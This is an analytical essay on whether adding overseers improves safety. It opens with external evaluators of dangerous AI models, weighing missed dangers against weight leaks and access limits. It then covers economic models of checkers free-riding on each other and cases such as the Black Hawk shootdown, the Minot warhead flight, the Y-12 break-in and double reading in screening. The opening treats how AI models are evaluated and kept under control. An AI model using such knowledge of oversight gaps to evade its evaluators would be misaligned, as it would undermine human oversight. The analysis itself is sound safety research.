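Suppose a model is dangerous, and each overseer independently has a 10% chance of missing the danger and a 1% chance of leaking the weights. Adding a second overseer cuts the chance that everyone misses the danger from 10% to 1%, and adds about 1 percentage point of leak risk. A third adds about the same leak risk but cuts the chance of a miss by only 0.9 points, from 1% to 0.1%. The third is worth having only if missing the danger would do more harm than leaking the model. A leak would do harm even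 if the overseers found the danger, because the thief would still have a dangerous model.

Developers can change this balance by limiting an overseer's access. An overseer that only questions the model through the developer's systems has no copy to lose, although it could still leak what it learns about the model's weaknesses. It may also miss more, because it cannot, for example, examine the model's internal workings or retrain the model to find out what it could do without its safeguards.

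Suppose limited access doubles the miss rate to 20% but cuts the leak risk to 0.1%. Three overseers with limited access would then have about a 1.1% chance of either all missing the danger or leaking the weights. With full access, the lowest chance is about 3%, which takes two overseers. But this comparison is too favorable to limited access, because without full access all three would miss a danger that shows up only in the model's internal workings. A sensible compromise might be to give one well-secured evaluator the weights and have the others test through the developer's systems.

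### Diversity and containment

Making units different helps against some shared causes of failure. If a separate team had written the software for Ariane 5's standby unit, that unit might have handled the oversized number. Using different engines would not help against Downer's example of a 20-pound swan, which will strain any engine built to withstand birds under 4 pounds.

Diversity does little to protect against units that can destroy the whole system. The engines on Downer's imaginary aircraft are already perfectly independent, which is the most that diversity could achieve, yet the third engine still makes the aircraft more dangerous. Giving that engine a different design would help only if the new design were less likely to explode. Similarly, recruiting guards from different places makes a single grievance less likely to turn them all, but each new guard could still be an insider threat.

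Designers can deal with a destructive unit by making it less likely to do damage, containing the damage, or leaving the unit out. The FAA requires engine casings that can hold the fragments of a broken fan blade, and requires designers to space engines apart on the wing. Containment can fail when the units share something, such as fuel. In August 2001, an Airbus A330 leaked fuel from near its right engine until none was left and both engines stopped.

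It is also hard to say how much separation is enough. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on keeping redundant wiring apart. The Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

AI overseers that use different test methods are less likely to all miss the same danger. Using different contractors can also help, because a fault at a contractor that serves several developers could affect them all. But an evaluator with an original method can leak a model's weights as easily as one with a standard method. A developer that wants many different evaluators therefore also needs to contain the weights, for example by keeping them on its own computers, ending access when the tests are over and requiring two people to approve any copy.

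## Why overseers who know of each other may do less

A reviewer who checks less carefully because colleagues are also checking may be making a reasonable choice, since careful checking takes time the reviewer could spend on something else. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice to find out how much less carefully each reviewer checks, and whether a group can miss more problems than a single reviewer working alone.

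### Cheng's model

Lian Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, turned the argument of Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* into a short mathematical model. A team of *n* checkers guards against a danger. Each one chooses its own miss rate, *q*, and pays an effort cost *c*(*q*) that rises as *q* falls. Missing everything costs no effort, and missing nothing would cost an infinite amount. If all the checkers miss the danger, each of them pays a penalty. Let *B* be that penalty multiplied by the probability that a danger is present. Checker number *i* then tries to make this sum as small as possible:

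*B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ + *c*(*qᵢ*)

The first part is the expected penalty and the second is the checker's own effort. The checkers miss problems independently of one another, so any loss of reliability in this model comes from reduced effort, not shared blind spots.

Suppose a lone checker works hard enough to miss only 1% of dangers, and a colleague with the same miss rate joins. The first checker's vigilance now matters only when the colleague misses, which happens one time in 100. The benefit of being vigilant has fallen by 99% and the cost has not changed, so the first checker slackens. The colleague does the same for the same reason. As both slacken, each one's effort starts to matter more again. They stop when the effort saved by slackening a little further would only just make up for the extra expected penalty. If all the checkers make the same choice, this happens where

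−*c*′(*q*) = *B* *q*ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is the marginal cost of vigilance, the cost of lowering the miss rate slightly further. Cheng proved that the equation's solution, *q*, always rises with *n*, so each checker does less in a larger team.

The team can still become more reliable, because it has more checkers. Multiplying both sides of the equation by *q* gives the joint miss rate:

*q*ⁿ = −*q* *c*′(*q*) / *B*

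Since *q* rises as the team grows, the joint miss rate falls only if −*q* *c*′(*q*) shrinks as *q* rises. Cheng expressed this condition as an elasticity, the percentage by which the marginal cost of vigilance rises for each 1% fall in *q*. A larger team misses less if the elasticity is above 1 and more if it is below 1.

Equivalently, the elasticity is above 1 if each halving of a checker's miss rate takes more effort than the one before, and below 1 if each takes less.

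### Three ways the cost of vigilance can rise

Cheng gave the condition but no worked examples. The table applies it to three cost functions, with the constant *k* chosen for each so that a lone checker misses 1%.

| Effort cost *c*(*q*) | Elasticity | Each further halving of *q* | One checker | Two | Three | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*(1/*q* − 1) | 2 | Costs twice as much | 1% | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
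| −*k* ln *q* | 1 | Costs the same | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2*k*(1 − √*q*) | ½ | Costs about 29% less | 1% | 4.6% | 6.3% | 10% |

The first function suits a search in which easy problems turn up early and the rest get harder to find. More checkers help here, but much less than the multiplication rule predicts. Under that rule, two checkers who each miss 1% would together miss 0.01%. In the model, each lets its miss rate rise to 4.6%, so together they miss 0.22%, over 20 times as much.

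The second function suits a check that repeats the same kind of test, where each repetition takes the same effort and catches the same share of the remaining problems. Two checkers each miss 10%, and together they do exactly as much work as one did alone. Adding the second checker therefore halves the first one's work but does not improve safety.

The third function might fit a job in which most of the effort goes into getting started. For example, a reviewer may need weeks to understand a reactor before noticing any fault in it, but paying close attention after that takes fairly little effort. Two checkers each miss about 22%, and the pair misses more than four times as much as one checker working alone.

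This last function violates Cheng's assumption that perfect vigilance is infinitely costly, since missing nothing would cost only 2*k*. The result does not depend on this violation, because adding a tiny cost that becomes large only when the miss rate is very close to zero would restore the assumption and barely change the figures.

More importantly, the table assumes the checkers divide the work equally. With the third function, two checkers have another equilibrium (a situation in which neither gains by changing what it does), where one still misses 1% and the other does nothing. The working checker faces the same choice as if it were alone, and so little danger gets past it that effort isn't worthwhile for the idle one. The pair then misses 1%, so the second checker neither raises nor lowers reliability. The equal division is also fragile, because if one checker slackens slightly, the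 other does best by working harder, which gives the first a reason to slacken further. If the checkers can watch and adjust to each other, one would probably end up doing all the work. The 4.6% figure is more plausible for two checkers who each expect the other to do half the work and cannot see whether it does.

The equal division of effort is the only equilibrium with the first function, but with the second, any division that gives a joint miss rate of 1% is an equilibrium, such as one with individual miss rates of 2% and 50%.

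The economist Hal Varian reached the same result as the middle row in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a study of computer systems. In one of his cases, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort and stays constant however many identical people join. But the best level of reliability for the group rises as people join, because a failure hurts more of them. In the example above, three checkers acting together would choose a joint miss rate of 0.33%, but acting separately they stay at 1%.

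Varian found that when people differ in how much they gain for the effort required, the one who gains most does all the work and the rest do nothing. An extra checker who is keener or more skilled than anyone already there can therefore still help, even if everyone else shirks completely. This favors choosing the new checker carefully over adding several at random.

In his simulation of guard forces, Ghaffarzadegan assumed how much each guard slackens instead of deriving it from the guard's incentives. If a site needs 10 guards and has 12, each works at 70% of full effectiveness, so the 12 do the work of 8.4. With 15 guards, each works at 60% and the force does the work of 9. With 20, each works at 55% and the force does the work of 11. Adding a few guards therefore makes the site less secure, but adding enough makes up for the shirking. He concluded that shirking alone wastes guards but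 doesn't make the policy of adding them backfire in the end. That follows largely from his assumption that effort never falls below a minimum, and Cheng's checkers have no such minimum. Shirking did make the insider problem worse in the simulation, because managers responded to weak security by hiring more guards, some of whom were infiltrators.

### When one person is enough

Some tasks need only one person to act. Once someone has reported a gas leak, a second report adds little. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this situation as a game. Everyone in a group gains *U* if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts loses *K*, which is smaller than *U*. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like somebody else to do it. So the best choice depends on what the others do.

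If the people cannot agree on who should act, the natural prediction is that each one leaves it to the others with some probability *g*. Nobody would choose at random unless acting and waiting were equally good. That requires the cost of acting to equal the benefit multiplied by the chance that everyone else stays out:

*K* = *U* *g*ⁿ⁻¹

If each of *n* people stays out with probability *g*, the chance that nobody acts is *g*ⁿ. Suppose the cost of acting is one tenth of the benefit. A person alone always acts. With two people, each stays out 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 1%. With three people, each stays out about 32% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 3.2%. With ten people, the figures are 77% and 7.7%. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 10%.

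This game is an extreme case of Cheng's model. The marginal cost of raising one's chance of acting is constant, so the elasticity is zero and extra people make failure more likely. People also gain nothing from having others in the game. Each person's average payoff is the same as if they always acted, because the risk that nobody acts offsets the chance of avoiding the cost of acting.

The prediction depends on people failing to coordinate. If a group names one person in advance to sound the alarm, that person has a reason to do it and the others can safely leave it to them. The prediction also depends on each volunteer's burden staying the same when several people act. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), that burden falls quickly as others join in, and a larger group can then be more likely to get the job done if the burden of volunteering is small enough. People also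 may not follow the formula closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of 3 to about 100 and found that willingness to volunteer did not change steadily with group size.

### What the checkers want

Cheng's checkers all dislike the same failure equally. Government agencies, however, often have their own goals, which are the focus of Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. In his model, a political leader decides how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies may want a different policy from the leader, and they choose their own policies or how much effort to put in.

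Ting found that extra agencies can help a leader when the agencies' preferences conflict with the leader's. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants. Several agencies can then do worse than one, because each has a reason to leave the work to another, including the sympathetic agency that would have done the job alone. Ting also found that a leader who can take the task away from the first agency may not need a second, presumably because the threat of losing the task can motivate an agency as well as a rival can.

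Anyone designing a set of checkers therefore faces a trade-off, because bodies that all care deeply about safety also have the most reason to rely on one another. Prasad and Tomaino (2014), in *Heterogeneity in Organizations*, studied this trade-off with a model of two workers who each develop a project when there may be money for only one. Workers who share a mission have less reason to work, because each benefits fully from the other's success, whereas workers with different missions each prefer that their own project win.

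In a simple version of the model, the effort required rises with the square of the chance of success, and a lone worker would succeed half the time. Two workers who each kept up that effort would produce at least one success 75% of the time. If they share a mission and only one project can get funding, each lowers their chance of success to one in three, and the pair succeeds about 56% of the time. If each instead values the other's project at only 40% of their own, and each is equally likely to have the final say, the pair succeeds about 60% of the time. The rivalry recovers some of the lost effort, but the winning project may not be one the employer wanted. Prasad and Tomaino found that employers should prefer such disagreement mainly when money is scarce and when they place a high value on getting something done.

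Overseers can check too little even when they are not in conflict. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modeled two legislative bodies that oversee the same agency and both benefit from its project. Either can pay for an audit of the agency's true costs, and both learn the result. Each may therefore wait for the other to pay, and for some audit costs they audit less than would be best for them jointly.

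Gailmard also found that better auditing methods can make this worse. Suppose the truth is worth 100 to each of two committees, and an audit costs 22. If an audit succeeds 60% of the time, a second one raises the chance of learning the truth from 60% to 84%. This is worth 24 to the committee that runs it, so both committees audit. If a better method succeeds 70% of the time, a second audit would raise the chance to 91%, which is worth only 21, so just one committee audits. The better method therefore lowers the chance of learning the truth from 84% to 70%. The committees' combined gain, net of audit costs, also falls from 124 to 118.

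Some evidence from Congress fits this picture. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013) found that Congress has less influence over agencies, relative to the White House, when more committees are involved. But the finding does not show that the committees were leaving the work to each other, because more committees may also disagree more, a factor Gailmard deliberately left out.

### Who pays when a danger gets through

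Shirking is rational in these models only because one checker's work can replace another's. It makes less sense if each checker covers an area that nobody else does. Varian compared this to a city wall that is only as strong as its lowest point. A builder cannot rely on the others to make up for a low section, so identical builders all put in as much effort as would be best for the group, however many there are. But such a group has no redundancy, and if the builders differ, the least motivated one determines how safe the city is.

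Where checkers do check the same things, their joint miss rate depends heavily on how they are penalized. In Cheng's model, each checker bears the full penalty if all of them miss the danger, and none if somebody catches it. In practice, a group that fails together might share a single penalty, or a checker might be penalized for its own miss even when a colleague prevented any harm. The table shows what the joint miss rate of three checkers would be under these rules, using the same three cost functions and keeping the lone checker's miss rate at 1%.

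| Who pays | *k*(1/*q* − 1) | −*k* ln *q* | 2*k*(1 − √*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all miss, they split one penalty | 0.23% | 3% | 24% |
| If all miss, each pays in full | 0.10% | 1% | 6.3% |
| Each pays a quarter for its own miss, and the rest if all miss | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.29% |
| Each pays in full for its own miss | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Splitting the penalty makes shirking much worse, because each checker risks a smaller penalty and has more colleagues to rely on. With the least favorable cost function, three checkers who share the blame miss about a quarter of all dangers. A modest amount of individual blame reduces shirking. If a quarter of the penalty depends on a checker's own performance, three checkers do better than one with every cost function in the table. If the whole penalty depends on it, each checker works as hard as it would alone, and the ordinary multiplication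 rule applies again.

Individual blame works only if someone notices misses that did no harm. A second checker can help, because any danger it catches is evidence that the first one missed it. So redundancy can discourage shirking if someone compares the checkers' results and holds each responsible. If the checkers report only a joint verdict, nobody can tell which one missed a problem.

Courts can also assign blame according to effort. Varian considered a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls below it must pay for the damage. He showed that this rule can produce the level of effort that is best for the group. The court has to know the right standard and how careful each party was, and a reviewer's attention is harder to judge than the height of a wall.

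### When checkers can see each other's work

Making effort visible can reduce shirking when it allows an employer or a court to reward effort, but it can also help a checker shirk. Varian studied what happens when one person chooses an effort level first and a second person sees it before choosing. Where reliability depends on total effort, this arrangement never makes the system more reliable than when both choose at once, and it can make it less reliable.

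For example, take the second cost function and suppose that a keen checker working alone would miss 1%, while a less motivated one would miss 5%. If they choose at the same time, the keen checker does all the work and the pair misses 1%. Now suppose the keen checker chooses first. Getting down to 1% would take effort worth 4.6% of its penalty and leave a 1% chance of incurring the penalty, for an expected loss of 5.6%. If it does nothing, the other checker will bring the miss rate down to 5%, so its expected loss is 5%. The keen checker therefore does nothing, and the pair misses 5% instead of 1%.

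Varian's remedy is to have the less motivated checker go first. The problem arises only if the keen checker cannot return later. If it could, it would see that 5% was still getting through and want to do more, so the other checker could do nothing and rely on the keen one.

Cheng's checkers meet only once, but real ones often work together for years, and this can sustain an agreement to work harder. With the second cost function, two checkers would both be better off if they cut their joint miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, but each would gain in the short run by breaking the agreement. Suppose each can see what the other does and will return to their old level of effort for good if the other slackens. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile for both if, after each round, they have at least about a 56% chance of working together again.

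Checkers who cannot see each other's effort would have to judge it by results. This takes a long time when dangers are rare, and even a careful checker can get bad results by chance. Working together repeatedly may also convince a checker that its colleague is reliable, which makes it tempting to do less.

A professional reputation works like the individual penalty in the table, since a checker can lose clients or standing for missing something that a rival found. Reputation can also reward effort directly. Gailmard included a private benefit of this kind for legislators, who can win publicity by exposing waste even if the information they uncover helps everyone. But publicity rewards work that people can see, and a reviewer who reads carefully and correctly finds nothing wrong may look the same to others as one who barely read.

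## What cases and experiments show about shirking

The models predict that people check less carefully when they know others are checking too. This is hard to confirm after an accident, because a skipped check looks the same whether someone was relying on a colleague or was rushed, misinformed or badly trained. It counts as shirking only if the person would have done the check properly had no one else been checking. Official inquiries into three American security failures explain well what went wrong, but they give only partial evidence about whether people shirked.

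### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone with help from an AWACS, an aircraft that tracks other aircraft by radar and directs them. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes the events.

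The fighters' electronic identification system gave no consistent reply, so each pilot flew past the helicopters once to look at them. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". The accident board thought the lead pilot could reasonably take this to mean that the wingman had identified two Hinds. The wingman had not identified the helicopters and did not tell the lead pilot that he hadn't. He said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

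The two pilots may each have relied on the other, as people often say. But the wingman maintained that his leader had already announced the attack, and that this relieved him of the duty to make his own identification. The officer who investigated the charges against him thought this order of events more likely. In that case, the lead pilot decided to attack before hearing the second opinion, so he was ignoring the extra check more than relying on it.

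There is better evidence of misplaced reliance between the fighters and the AWACS. An officer on the AWACS knew about the interception and had the authority to stop it, but he did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to an attack. The rules required the pilots to report unidentified aircraft to him, but they did not. The accident board gave this failure little weight, partly because the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. Each side could therefore expect the other to speak up if something was wrong.

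The AWACS controllers had electronic information about friendly aircraft near the fighters' radar contacts, but they did not warn the pilots. In an opinion reprinted by GAO, the accident board president said the controllers were unclear about their individual responsibilities and did not see the helicopters as an integral part of the air operation. Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), attributed their inaction partly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could.

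But much of the accident had nothing to do with shirking. The daily flight schedule did not give the helicopters' flying times, and their crews were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The F-15 pilots flew past too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings, and had too little recent training in recognizing aircraft. One official counted over 130 mistakes. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the AWACS to break off another interception, which suggests that some pilots resented the extra check.

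### Six nuclear warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads without its crew's knowledge. The Air Force was supposed to be moving cruise missiles with their warheads removed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot had changed which missiles would go, but the documents crews used each day still listed the original ones, so the crews collected a rack of six missiles that still had their warheads.

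Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the flight crew. The first group checked improperly, and the other three did not follow the procedure. If each group had an independent 10% chance of missing the warheads, all four would have missed them once in 10,000 times.

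The Air Force confirmed a longer list of failures at a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the missiles were not the expected ones but did not tell his supervisor. About 25 people failed to do something they should have done, and nobody missed the warheads for more than 36 hours.

The Defense Science Board emphasized causes other than shirking, though shirking is an obvious possibility with so many checkers. The crews thought they were handling missiles without warheads, which look the same from outside as missiles with them. This shared belief could make all four checks fail even if nobody was counting on anyone else. Some personnel did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required looking at it. Crews had also taken shortcuts. The first check should take about 45 minutes, and the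 towing crew was already connecting its vehicle while that check was under way.

The Air Force had also weakened the procedures that held individuals accountable. Crews once had to check serial numbers and sign a form each time weapons changed hands. The Air Force dropped this rule for bomber weapons but kept it for intercontinental missile warheads. Its inspections had also narrowed. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's investigation, called their scope "too thin" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

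At Barksdale, the crew that came to tow the missiles away found the warheads by following the proper procedure. This fifth check worked after four had failed, but too late to prevent the flight.

### The Y-12 break-in

On 28 July 2012, three protesters broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that the protesters cut through three fences before any guard saw them.

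The site's alarms worked. In response, one officer checked a camera but did not notice the intruders it showed. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the protesters hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers, who often arrived at night without warning.

Having several layers of security made it easier to neglect some of them. A fixed camera covering the break-in point had been out of service for about six months. Managers could tolerate broken equipment because guards could check in person instead, which the site called a compensatory measure. But the guards had grown used to false alarms, and a senior official thought these alarms and the overuse of compensatory measures might have made the guards complacent.

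The federal overseers drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves for their quarterly reports, and headquarters then used those reports to give the contractors high ratings, so what looked like several levels of review relied on one source of information. Federal officials said they could not press for repairs as long as a compensatory measure was in place, and one said they had been told not to evaluate how the contractors did their work. If so, they were following a policy of relying on others, which leaves the same gap in oversight as shirking but needs a different remedy.

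Funding pressure and divided management also contributed. The guard contractor had cut patrols after the government told the site to plan for less security funding, and a separate contractor maintained the cameras and alarms. Both contractor and federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults.

During the inspection that followed, an inspector found a copy of a written test in a guard patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, and many employees had received the questions and answers. Investigators found no evidence that the contractor had meant to cheat, but they doubted the testimony, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

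### Bystanders and social loafing

Unlike inquiries, experiments can compare how people act in the same situation alone and with others. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman treated shirking as another name for bystander apathy, the finding that witnesses are less likely to help when there are more of them. The best-known evidence comes from John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

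They put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the voices then seemed to have a seizure. All the voices were recordings, so each student was alone, but some believed that one other person was also listening, and some believed that four others were. The table shows how many students went for help. The last column gives the chance that at least one person would have gone for help before the seizure ended if all the listeners had been real and had acted independently.

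| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help within six minutes | Chance that at least one would help before the seizure ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 85% | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 62% | 84% |

Each person did much less in a larger group, but the victim's chance of prompt help hardly changed. Cheng's model predicts this when each halving of the miss rate takes the same effort. The result suggests that most of the 100 Genesis reviewers could have added very little, but it doesn't support Norman's suggestion that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. The groups were small, so the near-perfect match with the model is partly luck.

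Later research supports the effect on individuals. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined results from over 7,700 participants and found that people helped less when other bystanders were present, but that the reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies. One possible reason is that people recognize dangerous emergencies more quickly.

Psychologists call a similar effect social loafing, which means working less hard in a group than alone. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked blindfolded students wearing headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% as much when they believed five others were. At the lower rate, six people would still put in over four times the effort of one.

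Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found that people tried less hard in groups than alone, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations on average. The typical person in a group tried less hard than about two thirds of people working alone. This loafing shrank or disappeared when others could judge each person's contribution, when the task mattered to people, and when they thought they had something unique to contribute. People also loafed less when they expected their co-workers to do badly, so in a team of checkers, a colleague with an excellent reputation may make the others relax most.

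Loafing can be hard to see. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. They told half of them that a robot had already inspected the boards, and showed them the defects it had marked. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time on the boards and looked at about the same amount of each board, so a supervisor watching them work would probably not have noticed any difference.

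### What happens in the street

Evidence from real emergencies is more hopeful. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2019) examined security-camera recordings of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm or stop the conflict. Each additional bystander raised the odds of someone stepping in by about 10%.

Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, while Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment measured how often each person did, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. As in Cheng's model, a larger group can do better even though each member does less. In the conflicts Philpot and colleagues studied, on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

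Both patterns seem to occur in the street. Liebst and colleagues studied 764 bystanders in recordings of violence in Copenhagen for *Social Relations and Presence of Others Predict Bystander Intervention* (2019). Each person was less likely to intervene when more people were present. Knowing someone in the conflict mattered more than the size of the crowd.

Unlike the students in separate rooms, bystanders in the street can also see one another, so they can notice that nobody has acted yet and join in once somebody does. But a street fight is easy to recognize, while a checker usually has to find a problem that nobody has noticed. The camera studies are therefore better evidence of whether people will act on a known danger than of whether they will look for a hidden one.

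### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that can influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking the second nurse to agree.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of them and an independent check for only 36, or 1%. They did an incomplete check or none for the remaining 231.

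The required checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so primed checks may still prevent some errors. Westbrook and colleagues found that the checks took a lot of time, averaging 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

When nurses did a double check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to want a second opinion. But nurses who ask for extra checks may be more careful in general, and the study could not fully separate these explanations.

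A second nurse can find errors under good conditions. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned nurses to work with or without a double check in a simulated emergency. The double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and of a wrong dose from 9% to 33%. The nurses knew they were in a study, and people often take more care when someone is watching.

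Double checks are less thorough in ordinary practice. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a more recent simulation with hospital staff, participants typically completed only one of a double check's seven steps. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the main obstacles. Only the last resembles shirking. Poor double checks are therefore weak evidence that nurses take less care because they rely on each other, but they show that a second signature may add little.

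### Crews that monitor automation

A second person may not help much if both people trust the same machine. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) had students perform simulated flight tasks, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem that other instruments showed, and sometimes gave advice that the instruments contradicted. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the bad advice.

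The students were not trained pilots, but Mosier and colleagues (2001) found similar results with professional aircrews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. Crews made the same errors that earlier studies had found in pilots flying alone, and neither special training nor reminders to verify the automated information had a clear effect.

These studies cannot show how much of the problem was shirking. Each crew member might have left the checking to the other, or both might have trusted the aid. Either way, adding a second student brought none of the improvement that the multiplication rule predicts.

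### Two readers for a mammogram

Breast screening is probably the best example of a second checker helping. In many European programs, two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel often decides, which is called arbitration.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) examined a year of results for 805,206 women in England. Screening found 7,055 cancers, of which only the second reader had spotted 627 (8.9%). The first readers alone would have recalled 4.8% of the women for further tests. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.2%, but arbitration reduced this to 4.1%. With a second reader and arbitration, screening therefore found more cancers and recalled fewer women than it would have with the first reader alone.

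The 8.9% may overstate the benefit. The first readers knew that a colleague would also look, so they might have found some of the 627 cancers if they had worked alone. The additional cancers also tended to be smaller and less advanced. A fairer test compares double reading with programs that use only one reader. Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed such comparisons in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography* and estimated that double reading with arbitration raises the odds of finding a cancer by between 2% and 15%.

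Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) tested whether the second reader should know the first one's opinion. Over two years, a screening program in the south of the Netherlands switched each month between hiding the first reader's decision and showing it. The program found 83% of the cancers that came to light during screening or in the following two years when the decision was hidden, compared with 76% when it was shown. Hiding the decision required no extra reader, but it raised the share of women recalled from 2.8% to 3.3%.

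Even in breast screening, many second readings may be unnecessary. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software estimated each woman's risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas on the X-rays. Two readers examined the riskiest X-rays, and one reader examined the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, with 44% fewer readings. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the software's marks and how much from using second readers more selectively.

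### Joint audits

Financial audits are closer to organizational oversight, because the checkers are firms with their own costs, clients and reputations. France requires companies that publish group accounts to appoint two audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion.

Deng and colleagues (2014) modeled audits shared by two firms in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* Both firms contribute to the same body of evidence, so each is tempted to leave some of the work to the other. In their model, pairing a large firm with a small one can produce less precise evidence than a large firm would produce alone.

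The French results partly fit this prediction. In *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) looked for accounting adjustments that raised profits by more than a company's activities would explain. Companies audited by two of the Big Four, the largest international audit networks, had the fewest signs of such inflation, followed by those with one Big Four auditor and then those with none. But every company in the study had two auditors, so the results don't show whether two are better than one. Companies that choose large auditors may also have had better accounts to begin with.

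*Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André and colleagues, 2016) compared France with Britain and Italy, where companies normally have a single auditor. French companies paid more for audits, but their accounts were no better as measured by unexplained accounting adjustments. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) found no clear effect on audit quality when Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005. These studies give little reason to expect a large benefit from joint audits, though they could have missed a small one because unexplained adjustments are a rough measure.

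### Why some second checks work

The cases differ most clearly in whether the second checker forms an opinion before learning the first one's. The Dutch screening study is strong evidence that this matters because the same program used both methods. It does not prove that the readers were shirking, since someone who sees a colleague's opinion can work just as hard and still be swayed by it. Hiding the first opinion helps prevent both shirking and this influence. It is rarely hidden from nurses, and the F-15 wingman had already heard his leader's identification before he was asked for his own.

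Successful checkers also look directly at what they are checking. Mammogram readers look at the X-rays, and the crew at Barksdale looked at the missiles. By contrast, Y-12's federal overseers relied on the contractor's account of its own work, and the simulated flight crews relied on an automated aid although other instruments contradicted it. Someone who only reads another checker's conclusions can catch a mistake in the reasoning, but probably not something the first checker failed to see.

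It also matters whether anyone can tell who missed what. Screening programs record each reader's decision and can later compare it with the cancers that appear. Readers in England also take tests on X-rays with known answers. These records and tests make each reader's work easy to judge, a condition under which Karau and Williams found less loafing. Two nurses who sign the same form, or two audit firms that sign the same opinion, leave much less evidence of what each contributed.

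## How added protection can invite added risk

Even if no checker shirks, the people being protected may overcompensate by taking more risks, as when drivers go faster because their cars have seat belts. A nuclear site manager overcompensates by storing more plutonium at a site because it has more guards, and an AI developer does so by releasing a riskier model because outsiders have tested it.

The term covers any extra risk people take because of the protection, even if that risk is too small to cancel the benefit, though the name suggests that people end up worse off than before.

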